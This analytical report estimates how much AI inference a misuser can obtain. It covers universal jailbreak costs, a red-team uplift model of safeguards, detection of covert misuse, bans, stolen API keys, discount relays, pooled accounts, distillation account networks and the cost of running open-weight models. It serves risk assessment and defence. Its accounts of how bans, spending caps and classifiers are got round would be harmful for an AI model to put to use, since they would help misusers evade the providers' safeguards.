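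The useful share, u, can also change suddenly. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer almost any harmful question in a field as if it had no safeguards. It can raise u from near zero to near one for everyone who has it, until the provider blocks it. Anthropic has drafted a scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks by how much capability they add to existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The range of tasks determines how much of a misuser's work becomes possible, and ease of discovery determines how many misusers benefit.

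### What providers publish about bans

Anthropic gives four reasons for banning an account: repeated violations of its usage policy, creation from an unsupported location, breaches of its terms of service, and use by someone under 18. Neither its verification page nor OpenAI's includes the number of bans, detection times, or how much an account had used before its ban. An assessor who relies on these pages therefore has to assume a value for L.

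Even a published average account lifetime could mislead, because it would cover only the accounts that the provider caught. Suppose misusers open 100 accounts. The provider bans 60 of them after five days on average and never notices the other 40, which stay in use for 90 days. The published average would be five days, but the average for all 100 accounts would be 39 days.

How much a ban achieves also depends on how fast the misuser works. A ban on day 10 prevents none of that month's token use if the misuser reached the account's monthly cap in the first hour, but it blocks all later questions from someone who asks ten a day. Bans are therefore most useful against slow misuse, unless the provider detects misuse within minutes.

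### Turning evasion into lost time

Clymer and colleagues propose estimating how effective safeguards are by measuring how much of a misuser's time they take up. They call this an uplift model because it estimates how much risk an AI assistant adds.

The model starts from p(t), the probability that an attempt succeeds if a novice puts t days into it. This curve has three versions: one for novices with no assistant, one for an assistant without safeguards, and one for an assistant with them. Experts also estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the damage from a success (D) and the distribution of how long novices persist (f). The risk in each case is:

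**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

The integral averages the chance of success over novices who give up at different times. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

Two further quantities describe the effect of safeguards. Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day when nothing gets in the way. E(r) is the total time the novice spends evading safeguards to get r requests answered. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With them, the novice reaches the same point later:

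**p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)**

Suppose a novice needs answers to 300 requests and makes 10 a day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice finishes on day 90 instead, with the same chance of success.

The delay reduces risk only if it makes some people give up. Suppose that collecting all 300 answers takes 30 days without safeguards and 90 days with them, and that half of novices would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 90. Suppose also that an attempt has a one-in-five chance of success if the novice gets all 300 answers and no chance otherwise. Ten attempts a year would then produce one success without safeguards and 0.2 with them. If novices with no assistant would succeed 0.1 times a year, safeguards would cut the uplift from 0.9 successes a year to 0.1. But if 40% of novices would persist for 90 days, the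 uplift would still be 0.7. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimate of how long people will persist, which comes from expert judgement.

The equation for the risk with no assistant appears to contain a misprint. It uses the success curve for the assistant without safeguards, and none of the equations use the no-assistant curve that Clymer and colleagues define. As printed, the model subtracts the risk without safeguards from the risk with them, so the uplift could never be greater than zero.

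The delay rule also needs a correction. It assumes that novices keep making the same requests in the same order, however long evasion takes. If E(r) is large enough, the model predicts that a novice with a safeguarded assistant does worse than one with no assistant. A real person would probably stop using the assistant, so an assessor should not let the safeguarded curve fall below the no-assistant curve.

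### The separate test of bans

To measure E(r), the developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long the team takes. Real bans would leave the team less time to look for weaknesses and make the results more erratic, so the developer tells members when it would have banned them, lets them continue, and adds a penalty to their time.

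A second red team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. Clymer and colleagues describe this procedure for a hypothetical developer and report no measured ban times.

In the example above, the 60 days of evasion might consist of 36 days spent looking for weaknesses and 24 days lost to eight bans, at three days each. If stricter identity checks lengthened the delay from each ban to 14 days, the novice would finish on day 178 instead of day 90. If the novice could replace an account within an hour, perhaps by buying one from a network of fraudulent accounts, the novice would finish on about day 66. The same eight bans could therefore delay the novice by a few hours or almost four months, depending on how hard it is to regain access.

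The hosted-budget formula has no term for this waiting time, but an assessor can include it in N, the number of accounts. If a misuser uses accounts one after another for H days, and each lasts L days and takes g days to replace, N is roughly H/(L + g). Over 90 days, with accounts that last 10 days, a misuser gets about seven accounts if each takes three days to replace, but only three if each takes 20 days.

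E(r) can also grow in different ways. If each request takes the same extra effort, the example's 600 requests take 60 days of questions and 120 days of evasion, or 180 days in total. If the novice instead spends 60 days finding one universal jailbreak that keeps working, evasion takes no more time after that, and the total is 120 days.

Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release, and the developer to fix a dangerous weakness or restrict access within a month. In their example simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a response within a month was soon enough. The three-month figure depends on illustrative inputs, and a month would be too slow for a threat that develops within days.

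### When extra requests pay

The model also assumes that a novice wants a fixed number of answers a day and gains nothing meaningful from more. This assumption fits the threat in Anthropic's 2025 report on ASL-3, the stricter level of protection the company introduced for models that might help novices make weapons. In that threat, a misuser needs dozens of answers over several weeks. Such a misuser has to spend most of the time on other parts of the work and couldn't use a thousand answers in a day.

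Even for that kind of threat, the assumption is not entirely safe. The HealthBench results suggest that a novice who could pick the best of several answers would gain from asking again.

The assumption fails for automated hacking, where each new attempt is another chance to succeed. Suppose evasion takes 60 days, after which each agent run succeeds one time in ten, independently of the others. At one run a day, the misuser has an 88% chance of at least one success by day 80. At 20 parallel runs a day, the misuser has the same chance by day 61.

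The assumption also affects the safeguard test. In deployment, the hypothetical developer repairs known weaknesses every 24 hours, but during the test it also repairs them after every three answers a red-teamer obtains. Clymer and colleagues call this difference conservative because their experts judge that novices can't benefit from more than three answers a day. An agent can make hundreds of requests in the 24 hours between repairs, so the test would overstate how well the safeguards work against agents.

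An assessor could adapt the model to hacking by setting Q as high as the account's rate limits allow. The term r/Q would then shrink to hours or minutes, and E(r) would account for nearly all the delay. Clymer and colleagues consider their argument difficult to make where a small number of requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work.

### Detecting misuse across many requests

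A provider has to detect misuse before it can ban anyone, and a single request may reveal little. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where each request looks harmless and only the combination is dangerous. Its test uses 50 biology and 15 cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong.

The researchers scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A filter that judged one request at a time scored 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.76 on covert misuse, although they had trained it on examples of the same attacks.

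Brown and colleagues then had detectors judge users instead of requests. For each user, they took a history of 10 to 400 requests, kept up to 30 of the most suspicious and had a model assess them together. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model (Llama-3-70B), but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller one (Llama-Guard-3-8B). False alarms remained a problem, especially when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's traffic. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so providers can probably do better now.

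False alarms limit how freely a provider can ban people. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a misuser, and a detector catches 90% of misusers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 90 misusers and about 10,000 innocent people. Banning them all would be hard to defend, so a provider has good reason to offer flagged users an identity check and an appeal. But these steps give a misuser more time, and one with convincing identity documents might pass the check.

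This kind of detection works only if the provider can tell that the requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues assume a stable account but acknowledge that a determined misuser might use several. They argue that opening accounts takes effort and can look suspicious. They also cite a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved, though Anthropic did not report how the activity was spread across identities. Limiting each person to one account keeps the evidence in one place, so an identity check that lowers N may also shorten L.

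### What it costs to get past the safeguards

Safeguard tests have usually reported an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets a model to answer. The rate doesn't measure how much work the attack took, which an assessor needs to know to estimate a budget. Several 2026 studies try to measure that work.

*TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per harmful request by the success rate to get the effort needed for one success. It then divides this by the equivalent figure for the same model with no defence. If an attack averages 5 queries and works half the time on the undefended model, a success takes 10 queries. If it averages 20 queries and works one time in ten on the defended model, a success takes 200, so the defence has multiplied the effort by 20. An assessor could do the same calculation using days or banned accounts instead of queries.

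*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead lowers a successful attack's score for each extra step it needed. The deduction never exceeds 20%, so a successful attack that used every step allowed still scores at least 0.8, compared with 1 for an immediate success. This difference is too small to be much use in setting a budget.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half of the harmful requests. It tests ten small open-weight models against three kinds of automated attack, with at most ten queries per request. For one 4-billion-parameter model, extra safety training raised the computation needed by 43% for one attack and 16% for another, but the third attack's success rate after ten queries rose from 36% to 67%. A safeguard can therefore increase the computation some attacks need while reducing it for others,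 and a misuser will prefer the working attack that needs the least.

The two increases brought the average computation per request to only 45 trillion operations for one attack and 25 trillion for the other. A modern data-centre GPU can perform either amount in well under a second. For a hosted model, the provider does most of this computation, while the misuser pays for tokens and loses time and accounts. Ehghaghi and colleagues count only computation, so a ban adds nothing to their measure.

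*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field. In July 2026 their group, FAR.AI, tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each of four leading models, in five fields that included biology and cybersecurity. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The group found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even with 500 more jailbreaks designed by an experienced tester.

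These costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for pricing an attack. The tests also left out methods that adapt to the model's replies, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have weaknesses that the tests could not reveal. Even so, $278 is less than 1% of a novice's $30,000 budget, and the novice would pay it only once for each jailbreak that kept working. A novice with suitable tools would therefore spend little of the budget getting past safeguards like those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the provider would have to rely on identity checks and bans to limit the novice's spending.

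## How stolen, resold and pooled access raises the limit

Spending caps, identity checks and bans apply to accounts, but a misuser can use other people's accounts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) names three things that bound how many requests an attacker can send to a hosted model: money, the provider's limits, and the attacker's ability to get round those limits. The hosted-budget formula, min(W/p, N × r × L), has terms for money and the provider's limits. Getting round the limits changes the values of those terms, and cases from 2024 to 2026 give some idea of how much.

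### Stolen company accounts

A company in a provider's top standard tier may be able to spend $200,000 a month, 400 times as much as a new customer. Anyone who obtains one of the company's API keys, the secret codes the provider uses to identify whom to bill, can draw on the same allowance. Security firms call using stolen keys this way LLMjacking.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled this year. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). In one case thieves made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or about 17 a second (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). In several incidents the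 thieves switched on an AI service that the victim had never activated, so a cloud account can be worth stealing even if its owner doesn't use AI.

The number of calls is a poor guide to how many tokens were used. If each of the 500,000 calls had been a 100,000-token agent step, they would have added up to 1,000 runs of 50 million tokens, worth about $45,000 on Claude Fable 5.2. But calls vary widely in size. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has seen resellers make tens of millions of calls a day at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, or roughly a cent per call. MSSP Alert describes a 2024 case in which 80,000 calls in three hours cost the victim $24,000 to $30,000, or 30 cents or more per call.

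Dollar figures convert to tokens more reliably, though the mix of input and output still matters. At Fable 5.2's prices, $100,000 pays for about 112 billion tokens of agent work, or 2.7 billion tokens of short questions with long answers. One account in Anthropic's Scale tier could spend about $100,000 in a day at full speed. A total of $1 million is five times that tier's monthly cap, so the worst-hit victims probably had negotiated limits or accounts with no cap. Unit 42 says many providers don't limit the tokens an account can consume.

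The thief's p is close to zero, so money stops being a limit. A stolen account adds only one to N and its L is short, but its r can be hundreds of times that of a new account. A thief spending $100,000 a day would reach $1 million in ten days. Unit 42 has handled cases where exposed keys were in use within minutes and charges approached $1 million before the victim contained the theft. Neither Google nor Unit 42 reports how long discovery typically takes.

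### What relays charge

Most people who use stolen or pooled accounts pay a relay, a reseller that passes its customers' requests to a hosted model through accounts or keys it controls. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* is the best independent description of this market. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the relays' customers there include students, professors, hobbyists and companies. The usual price is 1 yuan, or about 14 cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens, and Qian puts the general discount at 70% to 90%. Some relays resell discounted or unused allowances and others use accounts opened with stolen cards, but the criminal share is unknown.

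*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), a post on the blog of the vendor Vectoral, reports larger discounts. The ten cheapest of its 49 relays had median discounts of 94% to 98%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $60, or roughly two cents per dollar of credit. The post gives the rate as $0.13, but that figure is 425 divided by 3,333, without converting the yuan to dollars.

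Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, bought access from 20 relays in October 2026 and compared it with the official services. One relay charged $1.50 per million fresh input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 15% of OpenAI's price. The amounts it deducted from the researchers' balance matched its listed rates to the cent. Another relay charged half the official price. Most of the relays had English-language sites, took a credit card or PayPal, and asked for a deposit of $15 or less, so a novice outside China could use this market too.

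At 15% of the official price, the 50-million-token agent run described earlier would cost about $14 on GPT-6 Astra instead of $92, assuming the relay preserves caching. Qian reports that relays that move customers between accounts often lose the cached text, and the customer then pays the fresh-input price to process it again. Without caching, the run would cost about $78 even at the discounted rate, and most of the saving would disappear. Wu and colleagues sent only standalone requests, so their bills don't show how often this happens in agent runs.

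Sugue describes the cheapest offer in the Google report, a service that sold unlimited use of advanced models for a flat fee of about $60 a month and left one victim company with almost $1 million in model costs. Google believes the service runs on stolen keys, according to David (2026) in *LLMjacking*.

One agent running nonstop at 30 seconds per step would process 8.6 billion tokens in a month, which would cost about $7,700 on Fable 5.2. A subscriber paying $60 for that usage would get a discount of more than 99%. But just 130 such subscribers would use about $1 million of access a month, so the seller can offer "unlimited" use only as long as it keeps finding victims.

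### Twenty-four thousand accounts

The largest published account network was allegedly used for a different purpose, distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of this. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

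That comes to about 670 exchanges per account. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens, the average account would have used 6.7 million, which would cost less than $270 on Fable 5.2 even if every token were output. A new account's $500 monthly cap would not have prevented that. By the same estimate, about 30 top-tier accounts could have handled all the traffic in a month. The companies didn't need 24,000 accounts for capacity, so they probably used them to hide the traffic and keep it going after bans.

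The number of exchanges per account also varied widely around the average of 670. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, according to Anthropic. If it used 500, each handled about 6,800 exchanges, ten times the overall average. So 670 would be far too low an estimate of the most exchanges a fraudulent account can make before it is banned.

Anthropic found that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. The post is strong evidence about N but weak evidence about L, because it gives neither the length of the campaigns nor the average account's lifetime.

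L would probably be shorter for someone seeking a weapon. Many distillation requests look harmless one at a time, and Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their volume, repetition and coordination. A classifier that screens for dangerous content would have little to block in such traffic, but much more in requests for malware or a pathogen, whichever of the 24,000 accounts sent them.

### Free access behind a new interface

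Pooling also happens without payment. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, searched for open-source projects that take the free inference in a chat website or coding tool and offer it through an independent API. They found 513 projects, 93% of them created in 2026, and traced 1,588 routes to 64 services. On 304 routes (19.1%), the software could select or rotate accounts, so a user with ten eligible accounts could draw on ten free allowances.

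Hou and colleagues could examine the terms of 62 services, 58 of which explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved. The software has evidently spread despite these prohibitions. The most popular project had 75,841 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks.

The study measures software, not traffic, so the number of people pooling accounts and the number of tokens they obtain remain unknown. It also leaves out paid plans and developer APIs. Because free allowances are small, ten free accounts are a poor substitute for one stolen company key for a billion-token search, though they might be enough for a misuser who wants 60 answers.

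### How each case changes the formula

| Case | Accounts (N) | Lifetime (L) | Price to the misuser (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen company account (Google, Unit 42) | One more, with the victim's high limits | Unpublished; perhaps hours or days at full speed | Near zero |
| $60 resale service (Sugue) | A pool of stolen keys | Until the seller runs out of keys | $60 a month, whatever the use |
| Discount relay (Qian, Wu and colleagues) | A shared pool | Relays replace banned accounts within hours | Often 10% to 50% of the official price |
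| Distillation campaigns (Anthropic) | About 24,000 | Unpublished; new accounts replaced banned ones | Unpublished |
| Repackaged free access (Hou and colleagues) | Several, where the software supports it | Unmeasured | Zero, for small allowances |

For a relay's customer, the account side of the formula becomes s × N × r × L, where N, r and L describe the relay's whole pool and s is the customer's share of it. The customer opens no accounts with the provider and, according to Qian, waits only hours for the relay to replace a banned account.

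A provider that bans a relay's account also learns less about the person behind the requests. It sees the relay's address and a mixture of many customers' traffic, so it can't easily piece together one misuser's history of requests. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found sellers supplying stolen access to people whose own providers had already banned them. For those buyers, the ban had ended L for one account but had not reduced their budget.

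### What a lone novice could buy

Organised companies ran the distillation campaigns. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. A novice has neither the staff nor the money to do this, so using N = 24,000 in a novice's budget would be a mistake.

A novice can still rent a small part of the same infrastructure. Qian argues that the proxy networks serve a large public market, and that Anthropic and the White House have misread them as something a few Chinese laboratories designed for themselves. If so, a novice's access depends on what share of a pool a few thousand dollars will buy.

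In the earlier example, a novice had $30,000, faced a blended price of $10 per million tokens and lost their only account after 1 billion tokens. Through a relay that charged 15% of the official price, the same money would buy 20 billion tokens. Of this 20-fold increase, a factor of about 6.7 comes from the discount and a factor of three from avoiding the ban. Those tokens would cost $200,000 at official prices. A pool of 20,000 accounts, each capped at $500 a month, could spend $10 million a month, so the novice would need only 2% of one month's capacity and would again run out of money before running out of access.

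If half the tokens are useful and each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, as before, the novice could make 100 attempts instead of five, and the chance of at least one success would rise from 41% to almost 100%. This case should worry an assessor most, but it assumes that the relay delivers the model it advertises.

Cheap tokens matter much less to someone who needs dozens of answers about biology, because those answers cost little even at the official price. A relay might instead let this person keep asking after a ban or avoid showing an ID.

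### Why resold access is not unlimited

Relays often give worse answers than the official model. In the first round of tests by Wu and colleagues, seven of ten low-price relays gave measurably different answers from the official model, compared with two of ten that charged the official price or more. The gap could be chance (p = 0.07), and the sample was not random. The relay that charged 15% of the official price for GPT-6 Astra answered 74% of the test questions correctly, against 99% for the official API. On Claude Opus 5 it scored 42%, also against 99%. The researchers chose questions that the official models could answer and cheaper ones tended to miss. A low score doesn't prove that a relay swapped the model, because adding instructions or changing settings could also lower the score.

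*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in an audit of three relays. Eleven of the 24 model endpoints tested failed a check that identifies a model from characteristic patterns in its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the relays. A hacker would notice such a drop because the exploits would stop working. An untrained person asking about biology might not, so swapping in a different model probably protects best against novices in fields where answers are hard to check.

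If a relay substitutes a weaker model, the misuser can lose the benefit of the discount. At 15% of the official price, a misuser can buy 6.7 times as many attempts for the same money. But if the official model succeeds seven times in ten and the substitute once in ten, those attempts produce slightly fewer successes. In the novice's case above, a substitute that succeeded once in 100 attempts would reduce the chance of at least one success over 100 attempts from almost 100% to 63%.

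Some relays also add to the token count. Five of the 20 reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. At the one relay where the researchers could check the charge, the customer paid for the extra tokens. An extra 4,200 tokens adds little to the cost of an agent that rereads 100,000 at every step, but it can make up most of the cost of a short question.

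The provider's classifiers still screen requests that reach the real model, so paying less for tokens doesn't raise the useful share, u. But behaviour through relays is erratic. Zhang and colleagues measured harmfulness scores ranging from somewhat below the official model's to nearly twice as high. In Wu and colleagues' second round of tests, one relay refused 29 of 135 harmless requests for Claude Opus 5, while the official API refused one. At another relay, three of the researchers' keys stopped working after safety refusals, though the operator's reasons are unknown. An assessor shouldn't assume that u is as high through a relay as through an official account, or higher.

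Relay operators can read everything that passes through their relays. Qian reports claims among Chinese developers that some operators sell their customers' logs, and warnings that leaked prompts could lead to fraud or blackmail. How common this is remains unverified. A criminal group might hesitate to reveal its plans to other criminals, but a novice may not consider the risk.

Relays can also close. Four of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified had done so by the time they wrote their paper. Over a shorter period, 11 to 18 days, Wu and colleagues could retest 19 of their 20 relays, and the other had restricted access to a particular coding program. A misuser who buys in small amounts loses little when a relay closes, so closures limit the budget only if replacements are hard to find.

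Victims can cut off stolen access sooner by setting spending caps and quotas for each model, as Google recommends. If every company capped its account at $5,000 a month, thieves would need 200 accounts to obtain $1 million of inference in a month. Restricting who may run a model can work even better. Wiz's *llm hijacking targeting aws* describes an attacker in November 2024 who held stolen keys, some with extensive privileges, but could not run any models because the victims' policies blocked it. Unit 42 warns that a cap protects less when the thief has administrator rights and can remove it.

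Heavy use also attracts attention. MSSP Alert puts an ordinary user's activity at 500 to 1,000 calls a day, so 500,000 calls in eight hours should stand out even at a large company. Someone who used a stolen key for 200 calls a day would be much harder to spot. Revocation therefore limits billion-token searches more than low-volume use spread over time.

### What would show that a provider's limits hold

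To show that its account limits restrict a misuser, a provider has to measure how much inference one person can obtain, including through other people's accounts. The most direct test is to buy access to its own models from relays. The provider could trace the purchases to the accounts behind them, ban those accounts, and record how long each relay takes to restore service. If customers regained access within hours, as Qian reports, the bans would barely reduce their budgets. An interruption of several weeks at every relay would be good evidence that L applies to people as well as to accounts.

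The useful figures for stolen keys are the time from first misuse to revocation and the amount spent in between. A median loss of $500 would justify assuming a much smaller budget than the cases above suggest. The largest losses matter too, because a misuser needs only one stolen key whose misuse nobody notices for ten days.

Resale prices are another indicator, and outsiders can check them. If opening and replacing accounts were expensive, relays would have to charge close to the official price or more. A relay charging 15% of the official price suggests that accounts are cheap, unless it is selling a weaker model. Outsiders therefore also need to test the relay's answers repeatedly over time. One low-price relay in the sample matched the official models in both rounds, though "low-price" could mean a discount of little more than 5%. A deep discount on a model that kept passing such tests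 would be strong evidence that the limits had failed.

A count of banned accounts proves little by itself, because it rises both when detection improves and when attackers open more accounts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before it ended, but the campaign's total still passed 13 million exchanges.

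## What running an open-weight model costs a misuser

A relay's customer still depends on accounts that a provider can close. Someone who downloads open weights needs no account, so the provider's rate limits, identity checks, logs and bans no longer apply. The misuser still has to pay for hardware and find time to use it, so the inference budget is not "effectively unbounded". The second budget formula, min(W/q, G × h × H), includes both limits. For the largest open models, hardware costs are high enough to matter to a novice, but a great deal of misuse is still possible.

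### The machine a leading open model needs

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in autumn 2026, is a good test case. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it starts from the earlier Kimi K3 and adds much more post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. All of the parameters still have to be in GPU memory, because the next token may need different ones.

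Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes for both models. Spheron rents out GPUs and has an interest in making this look easy, but its memory arithmetic is simple to check. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips hold 2.3 terabytes, which is enough, while eight B200s fall about 25 gigabytes short. A misuser using older H100s needs 32 of them.

Few novices own eight B300s, so most would have to rent them. On 12 November 2026, Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for eight at a "spot" price, which means the seller can take the machine back without notice. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave a much higher market price of $10.85 per GPU-hour on 28 November, or $86.80 an hour for eight. Sixty days of continuous use would cost about $78,000 at the spot price and $125,000 at the market price. A novice with $30,000 could rent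 the machine for about 23 days at the spot price or 14 days at the market price.

### What $30,000 buys in 60 days

How many tokens those days yield depends on the kind of work. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* replayed coding-agent sessions and measured 6,083 tokens a second per GPU, with each agent receiving output at 50 tokens a second. The per-GPU figure appears to include the cached text that agents reread, so the cost per token it implies can be compared with the blended prices of hosted models. K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3 and should run at about the same speed.

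One GPU then handles about 21.9 million tokens an hour, which gives:

**q = $10.85 / 21.9 million ≈ $0.50 per million tokens**

SemiAnalysis estimates only $0.10 to $0.14 per million tokens because it assumes rents of $2.26 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. A buyer with a long contract or its own data centre may pay about that much, but a novice renting by the hour in late 2026 will pay more.

At $0.50 per million tokens, $30,000 buys 60 billion tokens. The formula's hardware limit is higher, at about 252 billion tokens for eight GPUs each handling 526 million a day for 60 days, so the budget is the binding limit.

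Running K3.1 Pro privately gives the novice 60 billion tokens. The same money would buy about 34 billion from Anthropic, at the $0.89 per million estimated earlier for agent work on Claude Fable 5.2, so the novice gets less than twice as many tokens by running the model privately. The greater advantage is that nobody stops the novice after the first billion tokens.

For some tasks, "effectively unbounded" is close to the truth. Sixty billion tokens is enough for 600 attempts at "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, at 100 million tokens each. CAISI reported one success in ten for the older K3, so a novice who needs only one success could expect about 60. But the same novice could afford only about 6% of the tokens for a search that needs a trillion.

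Other terms of the formula limit richer misusers. A criminal group with $1 million could rent eight of these machines for 60 days and process about 2 trillion tokens. A state with $10 million would need 640 B300s to spend it in the same time, and might have trouble finding them. According to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written news brief, demand for inference has filled cloud providers' capacity.

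### Why a novice may get far less

The cost is $0.50 per million tokens only if the machine is busy every minute. Rental companies charge by the hour, even when the GPUs are idle. An agent that takes 30 seconds per step and reads 100,000 tokens at each step uses 12 million tokens an hour, so it takes about 15 such agents to keep eight B300s fully busy. With one agent, the cost rises to $7.23 per million tokens. A single 50-million-token run would then cost about $360, eight times the estimate for the same run on Fable 5.2.

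Older chips process far fewer tokens per second. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B300 vs H200*, an H200 handled 70 tokens a second and a B300 handled 5,944 at the same speed per user. At Spheron's spot price for H200s, that comes to about $13 per million tokens. Spheron also cites a deployment on 32 H100s that generated only 14 tokens a second in total across four simultaneous requests. At $70.40 an hour, a million output tokens would cost about $1,400, and the novice's $30,000 would run out after 21 million. Spheron expects better-connected H100s to do somewhat better, but the gap between older and newer chips is very large. Misuse of a very large model therefore depends on the supply of recent chips, which is a much tighter limit than the total number of GPUs in the world.

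Throughput also depends on setup. Spheron measured K3.1 Pro writing 2,073 tokens a second on eight B300s with 64 requests running at once. Lambda, another cloud company, measured K3 at 298 tokens a second on sixteen B200s with 32 requests. The tests used different chips and workloads, so the sevenfold difference doesn't cleanly measure the effect of setup, but an assessor who takes h from the best published benchmark assumes a competent operator. Spheron's guide makes setup easier, and estimates that going from renting four H100 machines to a working service takes about 50 minutes, most of it spent on the download.

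Renting does cost less for work that consists mainly of generating text. The 100,000 separate answers priced earlier at $36,800 on Fable 5.2 contain 900 million output tokens. At the speed Spheron measured, eight B300s would generate them in five days, for about $10,500 at the November index price.

### Commercial hosts

A misuser can also pay a company to host the model. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison counted seven companies offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Customers pay only for the tokens they use.

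The cost of running an agent depends on how much the host discounts cached text. The standard 50-million-token run would cost about $26 if the host charged a tenth of the input price for cached text, and $156 with no discount.

| How the misuser runs the model | Cost per million tokens of agent work | Tokens for $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight B300s at the November index price, always busy | $0.50 | 60 billion |
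| Eight B300s at Spheron's spot price, always busy | $0.31 | 97 billion |
| Eight B300s at the index price, running one agent | $7.23 | 4 billion |
| H200s at Spheron's spot price | $13.20 | 2.3 billion |
| Commercial host, cached text at a tenth of the price | $0.53 | 57 billion |
| Commercial host, no discount for cached text | $3.12 | 9.6 billion |

With a good cache discount, a commercial host would match the cost of a well-run rented machine without requiring any skill. But a host can impose all the controls that open weights were supposed to remove. Any one host's controls are weak protection because a misuser can move to another host selling the same model, or rent a machine. Using seven independent hosts multiplies N in the hosted-budget formula by up to seven.

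Moonshot keeps a little leverage over the larger hosts. Willison notes that K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could in principle use those agreements to require identity checks or monitoring, but the licence would not stop a criminal from running the model privately.

### Owned and borrowed machines

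If a misuser buys the hardware instead of renting it, no outsider is left who might notice the misuse. For K3.1 Pro, only a rich misuser could do this, since a server with eight B300s costs several hundred thousand dollars. Renting one for a full year at the November index price would cost about $760,000, so a group that expected to use it most of the time might well prefer to buy.

Smaller models can run on desktop hardware. The guide *DeepSeek V4 Flash* describes running that model at home on two DGX Sparks, small desktop computers that Nvidia launched at about $4,000 each. The 160-gigabyte download took four to five hours on an ordinary broadband line. At only 20 tokens a second, the pair would produce about 100 million output tokens in 60 days. That is few tokens for hacking by trial and error, but the pair could write sixty answers of 16,000 tokens each in about 13 hours, without anyone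 else seeing the questions.

Some misusers will run models on other people's hardware without paying for it. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that anyone on the internet could reach about 175,000 servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting open models. Thieves could use these servers much as they use stolen API keys. Running K3.1 Pro well, however, takes a server that can hold 1.56 terabytes of weights in fast memory. Few hobbyists careless enough to leave a server exposed own one that large, so exposed servers matter mainly for small models.

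### Who checks the person renting the GPUs

A company that rents out GPUs knows who pays the bill and can close the account, so renting brings back a weak form of N and L. The company normally knows much less about the work than a model provider does, because the customer's own software handles the prompts and answers, and the company has no record of them unless it inspects the machine.

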